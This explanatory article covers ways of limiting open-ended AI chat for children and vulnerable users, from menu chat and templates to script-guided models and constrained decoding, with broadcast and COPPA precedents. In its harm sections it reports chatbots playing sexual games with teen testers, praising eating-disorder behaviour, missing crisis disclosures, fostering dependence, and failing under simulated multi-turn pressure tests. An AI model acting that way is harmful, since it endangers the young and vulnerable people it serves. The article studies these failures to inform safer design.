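# Restricting open-ended AI conversation to protect children and other vulnerable users

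## What does it mean to restrict how freely an AI system can converse?

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most new ones run on large language models, which compose each reply using patterns learned from huge amounts of text. Companies usually offer these models as open-ended chat, in which users can type anything and the model's replies are limited only by its training and any filters the company has added. A company can also offer the same model in a narrower form, for example by giving users buttons instead of a keyboard or by making the conversation follow a psychologist's plan. A model's deployment mode is the form in which a company offers it to a given group of users, including what they can enter, what it can return and how the exchange can proceed. Narrower modes have drawn interest mainly as a way to protect children, patients and other people whom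 a bad conversation could seriously harm. The best-known case is Character.AI, a platform of user-made AI characters, which ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025.

### One message in four modes

Suppose a lonely 14-year-old girl opens an app one evening and wants to write "nobody likes me".

In menu chat, the user picks from prepared options and types nothing. A child might see buttons for "I'm bored", "Tell me a joke" and "I had a bad day", and press the last. She gets a reply that a writer prepared for that button, such as "Sorry about your day. Do you want to try a breathing game?" The reply may be a template, a prepared sentence with gaps that the software fills from a limited set or with a model's help. If the gaps take only prepared words, the company's staff can read every possible reply before any child sees it. The drawback is that a girl whose classmates have bullied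 her for a year and a girl who lost a hockey match press the same button and get the same answer.

A rule-based chatbot can let users type their own messages, but it replies only with text that people have written in a script. If a girl types that she feels lonely, software sorts her message into one of the script's categories, perhaps "loneliness", and sends the matching reply, which leads to the next question. *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2024) describes such chatbots as common in digital psychotherapy because they keep the conversation on a clinically validated path, though the dialogue is stiff and they require a great deal of expert labour. If the girl adds that she has stopped going to lunch so as not to sit alone, the chatbot can address the skipped meals only if the scriptwriters included a branch for them. Otherwise, it sends a stock phrase.

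A script-guided model writes its own replies but follows steps or strategies set by experts. In one version that Sun and colleagues built, experts supply the topics and key questions. The model first chooses a strategy for its next turn, such as asking a question, reflecting what the user has just written, or giving advice, and then writes a reply to fit. If a user mentions lunch, for example, the model can ask, "So lunch is the hardest part of the day?" and still reach the experts' question about a trusted adult two turns later. However, because the model writes that reply itself, nobody at the company has read it beforehand.

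Open-ended chat might produce the same sentence. It might also produce a list of ways to make friends, a story in which an unpopular girl turns out to be a witch, or a message written as an imaginary boyfriend who agrees that the user's classmates are worthless and promises never to leave her. The chat can run until two in the morning and pick up the next day where it stopped.

Bounded dialogue is the general term for a conversation whose topics, steps or replies are limited in advance. It includes menu chat, rule-based chatbots and script-guided models. Engineers can build each of these in several ways, with different guarantees.

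### What a company can limit

Each mode combines three things a company can set separately: what the user may enter, what the system may return, and how the exchange may continue.

Designers can easily restrict a child's input and a model's output separately. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, lists a design that keeps the questions fixed and uses the model only to classify whether answers are relevant and clear. A child could answer such questions in her own words without ever reading a sentence the model wrote. A story app can instead show three buttons and have a model write a new page for whichever one the child presses, so the designers control the input but don't know what the model will write.

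Continuation covers how long the exchange lasts, what the system remembers, whether it has a persona, and who starts the conversation. A company could allow open-ended chat but end each session after twenty minutes, delete the history overnight, remove the character's name and romantic backstory, and never send the first message. Sending the first message can also serve a commercial purpose. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) note in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* that Character.AI has sent users emails from new characters to get them to try more of its library.

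Restricting conversation differs from changing the model's training or filtering its replies. Training can make a model more likely to refuse or redirect certain requests in every product that uses it. A guardrail checks what goes into or comes out of a model. For example, a classifier might stop a message about suicide methods and substitute a helpline number. Both measures leave the conversation open, and neither works every time. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 test of moderation systems on conversations between young people and generative AI, in which even the best system missed roughly one risky exchange in three. A menu of text that people have read in advance has no such miss rate, but its typical failure is a reply that doesn't fit the child. Filtering and restriction can overlap, since a guardrail that blocks everything except arithmetic also creates a bounded dialogue.

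### Content harm and relational harm

Content harm comes from what a single reply says, such as dangerous advice or sexual material. For *AI Mental Health Apps*, a 2026 risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US advocacy group for children's online safety, researchers posed as 13-year-olds and documented the app Wysa playing adult sexual games with them and celebrating eating disorder behaviours. Anyone could tell what was wrong with one of those messages without seeing the rest of the conversation.

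Relational harm, which includes dependence, isolation and manipulation, comes from the continuing exchange and can arise even where no single reply is objectionable. "I'm always here for you" is a kind message to send a lonely girl once, but if it arrives every evening for six months while she stops answering her cousin's texts, it may be part of what keeps her at home. The worry centres on companion chatbots, which people use, or companies design, for continuing friendship, romance or emotional support.

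In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) coded 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and the companion app Replika, excluding those that were purely role-play. They coded how people relied on the chatbot separately from what happened to them as a result. Behaviours linked to overreliance, such as treating the chatbot as a being with experiences of its own or letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified, appeared in 63.2% of the conversations. Observable relational harm appeared in 10.5%, so at least five in six of the conversations with signs of overreliance contained no observable relational harm. Five conversations contained 60.7% of all the user messages flagged for overreliance.

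The chats came from adult volunteers, so the 10.5% figure can't be applied to 14-year-olds. It may be too low even for the adults, because a transcript seldom shows that someone has stopped seeing friends. But the gap between the two percentages is a reason for caution about rules that treat every sign of attachment as harm.

Limits on what the system may return most directly address content harm. Limits on input also help, because a user who cannot type cannot steer the model into sexual role-play or persuade it to act against its training. Limits on continuation are better suited to relational harm, because time, memory, persona and unprompted messages turn a series of replies into a relationship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) looks for causes of harm in the companion's traits, which also suggests limiting continuation.

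Each kind of limit also has some effect on the other harm. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions, using a model to play a user instructed to press for a particular harmful behaviour. On average, 9.8% of one-turn dialogues and 28.1% of seven-turn dialogues became unsafe. Part of that rise occurs because seven replies give a model more chances to fail than one. The simulated user was also pushier than most real ones. For a company considering a cap on length, however, the total chance of a bad reply is what matters, and a cap would lower it unless the user simply started a new conversation.

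Liao and colleagues also show that filtering alone handles relational harm poorly. A detector they trained specifically for companion chats scored 68 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A general-purpose detector that they had aligned with their list of harms scored about 37.

Users can become attached to a character even if it only uses pre-approved text. A reviewer would probably approve "I missed you!", and a cartoon animal could then send it every morning. Blake and colleagues recall the cult following of Sony's AIBO robot dogs, which had nothing like a modern language model. A menu-based character with daily greetings and rewards for unbroken use could well carry more relational risk than an open-ended homework helper that has no name and keeps no memory from one day to the next.

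### Who counts as vulnerable

Restrictions are mainly meant to protect young children, teenagers, people in a mental health crisis, people with eating disorders, and older people with cognitive decline, who face different risks. A six-year-old may believe that an AI character is alive and do what it proposes. A teenager probably knows it isn't alive, and is more at risk from sexual role-play or from a companion that takes the place of friends. Someone in crisis may need human help within minutes, so even a reply that only misses the point can be dangerous. For a person with anorexia, warm praise for self-control can cause harm that most readers wouldn't notice. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) identifies empathy that reinforces food restriction or thoughts of self-harm as a pattern that single-prompt tests may miss. An older man with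 dementia may need the same memory feature that a designer would want to remove for a lonely 14-year-old.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much the safety of an AI answer depends on who is asking. They collected answers to health and money questions from three leading models and had another model rate their safety on a seven-point scale, once with a profile of the user and once without. Identical answers scored 5, "safe", for an unknown user and 3, "somewhat unsafe", for a highly vulnerable one. Adding details that people say they would disclose did not close the gap. The size of the drop is uncertain because the rater was a model whose scores were not checked against human experts on a large scale, but scores fell for all three models and both subjects.

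*Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, reports a similar difference in mood. Vulnerable users had more volatile emotions and lower scores than healthy users while using the system, and the differences persisted afterwards. People who begin in a worse state might show that pattern with any app, but it is still a reason not to test a product on an average user and apply the result to everyone. Vulnerable groups also overlap. The girl who skips lunch is a teenager and may have an eating disorder, and the company will often know no more than her age.

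Young people commonly use AI in the ways that raise these questions. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) covers younger children too, reporting a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in the United States. Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The share was 45% among those who at least sometimes feel lonely and 31% among the rest. The survey does not show whether loneliness leads children to use chatbots or chatbots make them lonelier, but it does suggest that restricting emotional conversation would affect lonely children most, because they are more likely to seek it.

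### The central trade-off

The freedom that lets an AI system say something harmful also lets it respond to needs nobody foresaw. The mental health apps Woebot and Wysa lacked this freedom in 2018, when they relied on prepared replies. In an early test that year, the BBC sent them messages written as if by a child victim of sexual abuse. Neither app directed the child to emergency help, according to the BBC's *Child advice chatbots fail to spot sexual abuse*. When a tester wrote about vomiting to lose weight, the reply, as HerFamily quotes it, was "Sounds like a lot going on!" That sentence is harmless by itself, so anyone checking a script for harmful content would have approved it.

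An AI system that can converse freely is able to give a fitting answer, but not necessarily likely to. eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, questioned four companion services and found that most failed to refer users to appropriate support when their chats turned to suicide or self-harm. Saha and colleagues cite simulated teenage crises in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately nearly 80% of the time and pointed to relevant help in only 10% of cases. For dangers that everyone can foresee, a fixed rule may well work better than a free model. The case for free conversation rests on situations that scriptwriters did not anticipate and on uses that have little to do with danger.

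Blake and colleagues studied those uses in discussions among 4,172 members of Character.AI's official Discord, an online forum where half of the most engaged users were 13 to 17. They sorted what young people wanted from the characters into regulating their emotions, experimenting creatively and working out who they are. Of these users, 59% had made their own characters. Members of a fan forum do not represent all teenagers, and enjoying the characters does not prove that they are beneficial. But a menu that offers the girl a breathing game still cannot offer her a character she invented herself.

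If the narrow mode gives her too little, she may also leave for a service with fewer protections. This is called displacement, and it can offset some or all of the harm the restriction prevented. Displacement and the loss of a useful answer are both hard to see from inside the restricted app. Open-ended chat that goes wrong usually leaves a transcript, but if a menu has no button for "nobody likes me", the log records only that a user pressed "I had a bad day" and closed the app.

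## How have children's media and games used pre-approved content and menu chat?

Prepared text and menus are much older than language models. Television companies have long checked what children will see before broadcasting it, and in the early 2000s Disney ran an online game in which children talked to one another by picking sentences from a list. The people who designed these protections worried mostly about advertisers and strangers.

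### Checking programmes before broadcast

Regulators mostly leave broadcasters to check programmes before they air, and broadcasters do so because they are responsible for any breach afterwards. Ofcom's *A programme that is yet to be broadcast on TV or radio* (2020) explains that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has no power to approve programmes in advance. The rules are more explicit for advertising, where the Advertising Standards Authority tells UK broadcasters to have every advertisement cleared before transmission.

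Broadcasters that review programmes in advance can also restrict when they are shown. Ofcom's *Section one* (2021), the part of the UK Broadcasting Code that protects under-18s, sets a "watershed" at 9 pm. Television channels should not generally show material unsuitable for children between 5.30 am and 9 pm, and the change to adult material at nine must not be too abrupt. In scheduling programmes, broadcasters must consider how many children are likely to be watching, how old they are and whether schools are on holiday. A channel may show an 18-rated film even at noon if it locks the film behind a PIN that viewers cannot switch off, which works like an age check. Without a PIN, the watershed relies on a guess about who is watching, and a 14-year-old with a television in her bedroom can watch whatever is on at ten.

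The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, concluded in 1974 that children "cannot distinguish conceptually between programming and advertising". It therefore told broadcasters that it expected them to separate the two and to honour the industry's own limits on advertising time. The FCC's *Children's Television Obligations Of Digital Television Broadcasters* (2000) reports that advertising in children's programmes increased after the agency repealed its guidelines on commercials in 1984. It also reports that commercial stations showed markedly fewer educational programmes after the FCC decided that year to let the market supply them.

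Congress responded with the Children's Television Act of 1990, which limits advertising in children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays. The Act also requires the FCC to consider whether a station has served children's educational needs before renewing its licence. Under the FCC's 1996 rules, a station could get routine approval on this point by broadcasting at least three hours of educational programmes a week.

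### Why a cartoon character may not sell toys

Host selling means using a programme's characters or presenters to sell products in commercials during or next to their own show. The FCC restricts host selling in children's television. It also requires a break of at least five seconds between a programme and its commercials, with a message such as "and now a word from our sponsor".

The FCC also prohibits what it calls program-length commercials. If a station advertises a product during a children's programme associated with that product, the whole programme counts as advertising, which puts the station far over its hourly limit. Even a brief mention can be enough. The FCC's 2022 decision *In the Matter of Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation* cites a case in which a commercial shown during *Yu-Gi-Oh!* briefly mentioned Yu-Gi-Oh! trading cards.

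The 2022 decision concerned a commercial for a toy, the Hot Wheels Super Ultimate Garage. In late 2018, stations across the country showed it during episodes of *Team Hot Wheels*, in most cases 11 times over eight episodes. The broadcasting company Sinclair had supplied the programme with the commercial already in it, and reported that 85 of its own stations had aired it. Other companies' stations had aired it too. One of those companies explained that the network controlled all the commercial time and that its station could not insert advertisements. The FCC replied that a station cannot delegate its responsibility, whatever the technical constraints, and that airing the commercial by accident was no excuse. The commissioners later confirmed the fines by three votes to two, according to the law firm Wiley's *Children's Programming Commercial Limits Violations Result in $3M Fine for Broadcasters*.

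British rules reach a similar result through two codes. Ofcom's *Section nine* (2024) requires broadcasters to keep editorial content distinct from advertising and bans product placement in programmes made mainly for under-16s. The ASA enforces a separate code for broadcast advertisements. Under that code, anyone who appears regularly in a UK children's programme, including puppets, may not endorse products of special interest to children before 9 pm. Advertisements for a programme's merchandise also may not air within two hours before or after the programme.

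All these rules apply even if the advertisement is honest and the toy is harmless. They exist because a child trusts the character, and an advertiser can exploit that trust without saying anything objectionable. In that respect they are closer to today's concern about relational harm than to rules against violence or swearing. They have also been hard to extend to interactive media. The FCC applied its host-selling limits to websites in 2004, then narrowed them in 2006 and exempted some third-party sites.

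### Privacy law and children's chat

A conversation between children can't be reviewed in advance the way a television episode can. In the United States, the law that most affected how companies handled this problem was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has enforced a detailed rule under it since April 2000.

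Under the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2013), an online service for children must notify a parent and get consent before it collects personal information, such as a full name, home address or phone number, from a child under 13. The service must get consent in a way that gives reasonable assurance that the person consenting is the parent, such as a signed form, a card payment or a call to trained staff. "Collecting" includes letting a child make the information public, so a chat box counts even if nobody asks the child for anything. The FTC's reason is that once a child has posted the information, it is too late to ask a parent.

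The original rule had an exception for companies that screened messages. If an 11-year-old typed her phone number into a game's chat, the company had not "collected" the number as long as it removed it before anyone else saw the message and also deleted it from its own records. People called this the 100% deletion standard because companies had to remove all such information, so a filter that caught 99 of every 100 phone numbers would have failed.

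To let children chat, a company could ask every child's parent for consent, pay staff to read messages before releasing them, or replace typing with a menu of prewritten sentences. A child who can send only sentences such as "Let's go to the playground!" cannot give away her phone number through the chat, so the company has no personal information to delete from her messages and does not need a parent's consent for them. This made menu chat an attractive way to comply with COPPA, especially for a free game that wanted children to start playing at once. That follows from how the rule worked, but it does not show that any particular company chose menus for that reason. Disney was already discussing them in 1996, two years before Congress passed the law.

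The FTC loosened the standard in 2013. Companies had argued that requiring perfection discouraged them from using automated filters, which might be more consistent than human monitors. The Institute for Public Representation, a public-interest law clinic, doubted that the filters worked well enough. The FTC sided with the companies and now asks for "reasonable measures to delete all or virtually all personal information" before a child's message becomes public. This change made typed chat with a good filter much easier to offer and reduced the legal advantage of menus.

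The latest amendments kept the 2013 standard for screened messages, and the phrase "all or virtually all" was still in the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* (2013) in August 2026. Companies had to comply with most of the amendments by April 2026. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) adds government identifiers and biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints and faceprints, to the definition of personal information. It also clarifies how a service with a mixed audience may ask visitors' ages. One company wanted an exemption for photographs collected to estimate a child's age, but the FTC did not grant it.

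COPPA's screening standard targets personal information, so it does little about other harmful things children say to each other. A company could pass on the message "Nobody likes you" and still comply. The standard also fits chatbots poorly, because it covers information that a child would otherwise make public. A chatbot company that stores what a child types is collecting the information itself, and deleting a phone number before other users see it would not change that. A menu would still help, because a child who could only choose preset messages couldn't type in her address.

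### How Disney arrived at SpeedChat

Randy Farmer helped build Habitat, one of the first graphical online worlds, and later advised Disney on making one for children. He describes the Disney work in Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007).

In 1996 Disney was considering HercWorld, an online world to accompany its film *Hercules*. Farmer asked what standard he should use to decide whether a message was acceptable. He was told, "No kid will be harassed, even if they don't know they are being harassed." His team concluded that chat was impossible because meeting that standard would take far too much moderation.

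Someone from Disney suggested letting children build sentences from a limited vocabulary of safe words. Disney's project manager objected that his previous employer had tried this in KA-Worlds, a project to connect children in hospital. The developers had spent several weeks on drop-down menus containing only basic grammar and harmless nouns such as animals and cars. A 14-year-old boy who tried the menus wrote "I want to stick my long-necked Giraffe up your fluffy white bunny" within minutes.

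Farmer heard this story in a meeting and published it 11 years later, so some details may be embellished. The problem is real, though. The developers of KA-Worlds had approved every word, but the boy's joke depended on how he combined them, and no one can check every combination. If a sentence has six gaps and each gap offers 20 words, children can make 20⁶, or 64 million, different sentences.

HercWorld never opened. A few years later, Farmer's company built a small chat world for Zoog Disney, a block of programmes for pre-teens. This time, children chose from dozens of complete sentences. The project manager called it "Chatless Chat". Disney ran it for about six months, and Farmer doubts it was ever very popular.

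Menu chat returned as SpeedChat in Toontown Online, a game that Disney made with Schell Games and released in 2003 (Doyle, 2025, *Entering the Tooniverse*). Players picked a subject and then a sentence from a submenu. Some sentences were templates. If a player chose "I need to find …", the game offered the names of items the player needed for current quests. The templates made the menu far more useful without letting children add their own words, and Disney's writers could still know everything it might produce.

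Disney also let children who knew each other talk more freely. With a parent's permission, a child could get a secret code, print it out and hand it to a friend at school. Once the friend entered the code, the two could chat directly. Disney assumed that children would exchange codes in person and so wouldn't be strangers. SpeedChat had no sentence for passing on a code, so children couldn't use it to give codes to strangers.

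Then Disney gave players houses with movable furniture. As Habitat Chronicles describes it, a player would invite another to visit and arrange the furniture into the shape of a 4, for example. The visitor wrote down the number and picked "Okay" from the menu of approved sentences to tell the host to continue. They repeated this for each character until the visitor had the whole code. Farmer had warned of this kind of workaround in 1996, when a HercWorld designer proposed letting children push stone blocks around and he pointed out that they would use them to spell swear words and phone numbers.

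Farmer learned of the furniture method from an acquaintance and gives no figures for how many children used it. Most players probably never bothered, since it was slow and required them to move furniture. He also mentions players who posted their codes on message boards. Disney's greater concern would be an adult patient enough to use the furniture method with a child he had just met, because the menu offered no protection once the two had exchanged a code.

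### Club Penguin and Roblox

Other companies offered both menu chat and typing. Club Penguin, a virtual world for children that opened in 2005 and that Disney later bought, had two levels of chat. In Ultimate Safe Chat, a child could choose only from a list of prepared messages. In Standard Safe Chat, the child could type, and software checked each message for bad language and personal details before other players saw it. Parents could limit their own child to the menu without limiting everyone else, but they had to know that the setting existed.

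Roblox, a platform of user-made games, has more recently focused on whom children talk to. In January 2026 it began requiring users worldwide to pass an age check, usually a face scan, before they could chat. It sorts users into age groups and generally limits chat to people of a similar age. For children under nine, chat is off unless a parent allows it. Roblox still filters messages, but children who can chat may type their own messages to people the system judges to be close to their age. Age matching won't stop one 12-year-old from bullying another, and it depends on estimating age correctly.

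### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Disney used SpeedChat to protect children from other players by limiting the messages they could receive to a list it had approved. A chatbot's messages come from the product itself rather than another player, so the equivalent would be a list of approved replies. A story app with buttons and model-written pages might look like SpeedChat, but its pages wouldn't come from an approved list. Roblox's age groups don't transfer to chatbots either, since matching a chatbot with users of a certain age doesn't make it safe.

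Children would also have much less success getting around a rule-based chatbot's fixed menu from inside. The furniture trick depended on someone else recognizing the shape of a 4 and understanding why it was there, which a rule-based chatbot can't do. An open-ended model could, because it can follow a code or a game of pretend that the user invents. In Toontown, children had a reason to stay and work around the menu, because the game and the people they wanted to talk to were both there. A child who is bored with a menu chatbot is more likely to open another app than to look for a workaround.

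SpeedChat's success as a product also depended on its designers knowing what players would need to talk about, which they did because they had written the quests. Many chatbot designers don't have this knowledge. If two children are trying to find the same item, a menu can give them most of the sentences they need. For a lonely 14-year-old who wants to write "nobody likes me", the menu's writer has to guess what happened to her. Menu chat will probably work better for a spelling game or a hospital admission form than for friendship or distress. Farmer's team felt that removing chat had "gutted" even a game, HercWorld, because children would see one another playing but could hardly play together.

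Television's rules are harder to apply to generated text. In the Hot Wheels case, the stations could have avoided the fine by watching the programme before airing it. A company whose chatbot composes its replies cannot review them in advance, although it can test the model on thousands of sample conversations. The FCC's position that stations are responsible for programmes they get from others, as they got *Team Hot Wheels* from Sinclair, is easier to apply. Many companies build chatbots on models they buy from someone else, and a regulator could hold them responsible for the output in the same way, whether or not current chatbot laws do.

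The host-selling rules may be the most useful precedent for companion chatbots. Regulators thought a cartoon character's influence on children was too strong to let it sell them toys, even though a television character speaks to every child at once and can't hear any of them. A companion chatbot can answer a child by name and remember what she said yesterday. If it also urges her to buy a subscription or come back tomorrow, no five-second break separates the sales pitch from the rest of the conversation. A company could forbid its characters to promote the service without restricting anything else they talk about.

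This argument is weaker for older children. The FCC's advertising limits cover programmes for children aged 12 and under, and COPPA covers children under 13. Both reflect beliefs about young children that don't automatically apply to teenagers, who usually recognize an advertisement. Some British rules cover older children, such as the ban on product placement in programmes for under-16s. But a company can't justify removing open-ended chat for 17-year-olds simply by citing the precedent of children's television.

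The Children's Television Act capped advertising and made educational programming part of a station's case for keeping its licence, because Congress had found that commercial broadcasters had little incentive to provide it. COPPA put no similar duty on games. A company could comply by offering children a few dozen pre-approved sentences, whether or not children found them useful.

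## How are menus, templates and guided dialogues built, and what does each guarantee?

Disney's writers could read every sentence in SpeedChat's menu before a child saw it. Chatbot designers can also review all of the text in advance, review only part of it, or give up advance review to get replies that fit the child better.

Some properties of a chatbot are guarantees, meaning the software can't violate them. Barring bugs, a menu chatbot with 50 screens can show only those 50. Other properties are tendencies, which usually hold. Avoiding descriptions of suicide methods is a tendency even if a model does it 99,999 times in 100,000, and testers can only estimate how often the model fails.

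### Menus and dialogue trees

Programmers usually build menu chat as a state machine. Each state is a point in the conversation, with one message and a few buttons, and each button leads to another state. The program shows the message, waits for the child to press a button, then moves to the next state. It doesn't have to interpret anything, because each button has only one meaning. In a dialogue tree, the strictest version, branches never rejoin.

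Suppose every screen has four buttons and a conversation lasts eight turns. A child can take 4⁸, or 65,536, different paths. If branches never rejoined, the writers would need 87,381 screens. In practice, they send many branches back to the same places, such as a main menu or a breathing exercise. They may then need only about 50 screens, which a psychologist could read in an afternoon.

Someone who reads the screens one at a time can miss a reply that is harmless by itself but awful in context, such as "Great, well done!" after "My dog died". A careful reviewer therefore also reads each button together with the screen it leads to, which makes 50 × 4 = 200 pairs. Software can check other properties across all 65,536 paths, such as whether a child can always reach the helpline screen.

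Menus most often fail because the right button is missing or the reply is too vague. If hundreds of paths lead to one screen, its text has to suit every child who arrives there. Designers can make the chatbot remember, for example, that a child pressed "Someone hurt me" and change later messages accordingly, but each fact it remembers makes it harder to review. Ten such yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, so 50 screens could appear in as many as 51,200 versions.

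### Templates

A template is a sentence with gaps, called slots. The writer lists the words that may fill each slot, and the program picks among them according to what the child has pressed or typed. A template with three slots and 20 possible words for each can produce 20³, or 8,000, sentences. At five seconds a sentence, a reviewer would need about 11 hours to read them all, which is possible once but tedious after every small change. Most reviewers would probably read the 60 words and a sample of the sentences.

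That review ensures that each word is acceptable, but users can still combine the words into unacceptable sentences, as the boy with the giraffe showed the developers of KA-Worlds. Templates can also produce unacceptable sentences when no one is trying to misuse them. "It's great that you've been … more often!" works with "drawing" and "playing outside", but not with "skipping lunch". Designers can forbid particular combinations, but only those they think of.

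The guarantee disappears if the program copies a child's typed words into a slot. If a girl types "like I deserve to be hurt" and the template is "It makes sense that you feel …", the program would repeat her words with apparent approval. Letting a language model fill the slot has a similar effect, since the model could put almost anything there.

Nobody could review freely written replies this way. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a reply of 20 tokens, or about 15 English words, has 50,000²⁰ possibilities, roughly 10⁹⁴. Almost all are gibberish the model would never write. But even if only five tokens were plausible at each step, there would still be about 95 trillion replies, which would take someone three million years to read at one per second.

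### Choosing from approved replies

A company can let children type and still send only approved text. A classifier, a model that sorts messages into categories, scores each category. The program sends the approved reply for the highest-scoring category, or asks the child to rephrase if no score is high enough. A large language model can also sort the messages if the software restricts its answer to one category from a list.

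The company can guarantee which replies exist, but not that a child gets the right one. It has to estimate how often that happens by testing the classifier on messages that people have sorted. Suppose one message in 1,000 discloses abuse or self-harm, and the classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of other messages. In 100,000 messages, it would catch 95 disclosures, miss five and raise 1,998 false alarms. Making it more sensitive would catch some of the missed five, but more children would get a helpline number after typing "this homework is killing me". If that happened often, they might stop reading the helpline message.

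The BBC's 2018 tests, in which Woebot and Wysa mishandled a report of child sexual abuse, show how serious a mismatch between message and reply can be. Both apps had ratings that marked them as suitable for children, the BBC reported, and according to HerFamily they were supposed to flag dangerous situations. Anne Longfield, then Children's Commissioner for England, said they should be able to "recognise and flag for human intervention" a clear danger to a child. A tester who disclosed vomiting to lose weight got the reply "Sounds like a lot going on!", which would suit a child with exams and a new baby brother. Approving a reply's wording therefore doesn't make it suitable for every message that might trigger it. Because children can type anything, reviewers can't read every message and reply together, as they can with a menu.

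The design with fixed questions is stricter because the model only classifies each answer as relevant or not. The program moves to the next question if the model returns "relevant" and repeats the current one otherwise.

A relevance check can classify an answer correctly and still miss a sign of danger. If the program asks "Who do you live with?" and a boy types "my uncle, he hurts me", his answer passes as relevant, and the program goes on to ask whether he has any pets. To avoid this, designers need a separate check for danger that runs before the relevance check, and someone to act on its warnings.

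### Restricting a model token by token

Programmers can also control a language model while it writes. They first define a grammar, which in this context means exact rules for which strings of text are allowed. A common example is JSON, a format of labelled fields that other software can read. Restricting a model to such rules is called constrained decoding, and it works the same way at every step:

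1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. The software works out which tokens would keep the text within the grammar.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, *Z*, so that they again add up to one, and picks the next token from them.

An allowed token with probability *P* therefore ends up with probability *P*/*Z*. *Z* is never more than one, so dividing by it can't lower the probability. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Constrained Decoding* to prove that the method can't make a correct answer less likely, as long as the grammar allows that answer and the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. If the grammar excludes the correct answer, its probability falls to zero.

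That exception matters for a chatbot that sorts children's messages. Suppose a model would label a message "abuse" with 90% probability, "sadness" with 6% and "school" with 4%, but the designers left "abuse" off the list. *Z* is 0.10, so "sadness" rises to 60% and "school" to 40%. The program receives a valid label, with no sign that the model originally gave both labels a low probability. Designers could add the label "none of these", or have the software alert someone whenever *Z* is low.

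If the grammar allows a free-text field, the software guarantees that the field exists but not that its contents make sense. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of outputs had the required structure, depending on the model; with constraints, all of them did. Some errors of substance also disappeared, such as prices written as text instead of numbers. But on a task that required a web search and an email, one model produced a correctly structured email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It got full marks because the scoring checked only that the required parts were present, so dangerous advice in the same field would also have passed.

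Constrained decoding does not always produce output in the required form. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that it raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% in tests of six models. One likely reason for the remaining failures is that some outputs reached the length limit before the model had closed the last field. A company should therefore check the finished text before showing it to anyone, and keep an approved reply ready in case the text fails.

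### Scripts that a model puts into words

A script-guided system chooses a strategy and then words a reply to fit it. *Move by Move* describes variants in which the same model does both and others in which a separate planner chooses the strategy. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use separate models for motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. One model selects the type of statement and another writes it.

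*CCD-CBT* (2026) describes a more elaborate system for simulating cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps patients examine the thoughts behind their distress. Four models together track the state of the session and choose a counselling strategy. Software checks that the state and strategy are valid, and ends the session after a maximum number of turns so that the dialogue can't loop. A "therapist" model then writes the reply using the strategy, the conversation so far and a diagram of the patient's beliefs as the system currently understands them.

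Ordinary code can guarantee that the chosen strategy is on the list, that topics come in the right order, and that the session ends at turn 20. If experts insist on an exact question, the code can send their wording itself instead of asking the model to include it. But code can't guarantee that a reply follows the chosen strategy. If the strategy is "reflect what the user said" and a girl has mentioned skipping lunch, the model might write "So you're hiding from everyone", which is an accusation. A second model could compare the reply with the strategy, but it makes mistakes too.

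Before release, reviewers can read the script and the list of strategies, then test the replies on sample conversations. How well these tests work depends on who judges the replies. According to *Move by Move* (2026), developers of strategy-guided systems have mostly measured how closely the wording matches reference replies, or used models as judges, rather than asking clinicians. Matching wording is a poor measure in counselling, because two good replies may share hardly any words.

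### A conversation tree for children

*Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (Figueiredo, 2025) describes a complete design of this kind. Figueiredo wanted an agent that would help children think through their homework, and considered fixed scripts too rigid to adapt to different levels of knowledge. The first study followed nine Brazilian children aged 9 to 11, their parents and five teachers for seven weeks. Some children asked for help as soon as they got stuck, others repeated a failing question until a parent stepped in, and some were too embarrassed to ask. Figueiredo turned the parents' ways of helping into a five-part "conversation tree".

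- **System rules.** The agent first asks for the child's school grade and whether the child wants school help, discovery or entertainment. It keeps this information in mind throughout, and asks guiding questions instead of giving answers.
- **Modes.** The agent acts as a tutor for school, a guide for discovery and a friend for entertainment. Each role has a tone for each grade, based on a theory of child development and a formula for reading difficulty.
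- **Customization.** In the school and discovery modes, children say whether they know "little", "some" or "a lot" about the topic. If a child later writes something like "I don't understand", the agent simplifies.
- **Assessment.** At the end of a task, the agent gives a quiz. A wrong answer starts another round of guidance.
- **Games.** In entertainment mode, the agent makes up riddles and puzzles from a template for the child's grade.

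Figueiredo implemented this tree as instructions in a system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. The model, GPT-4o-mini, usually follows the instructions, but no software prevents it from skipping the quiz or giving a child the answer. The tree therefore makes the intended steps likely but doesn't guarantee them, even though its diagram would look like a state machine.

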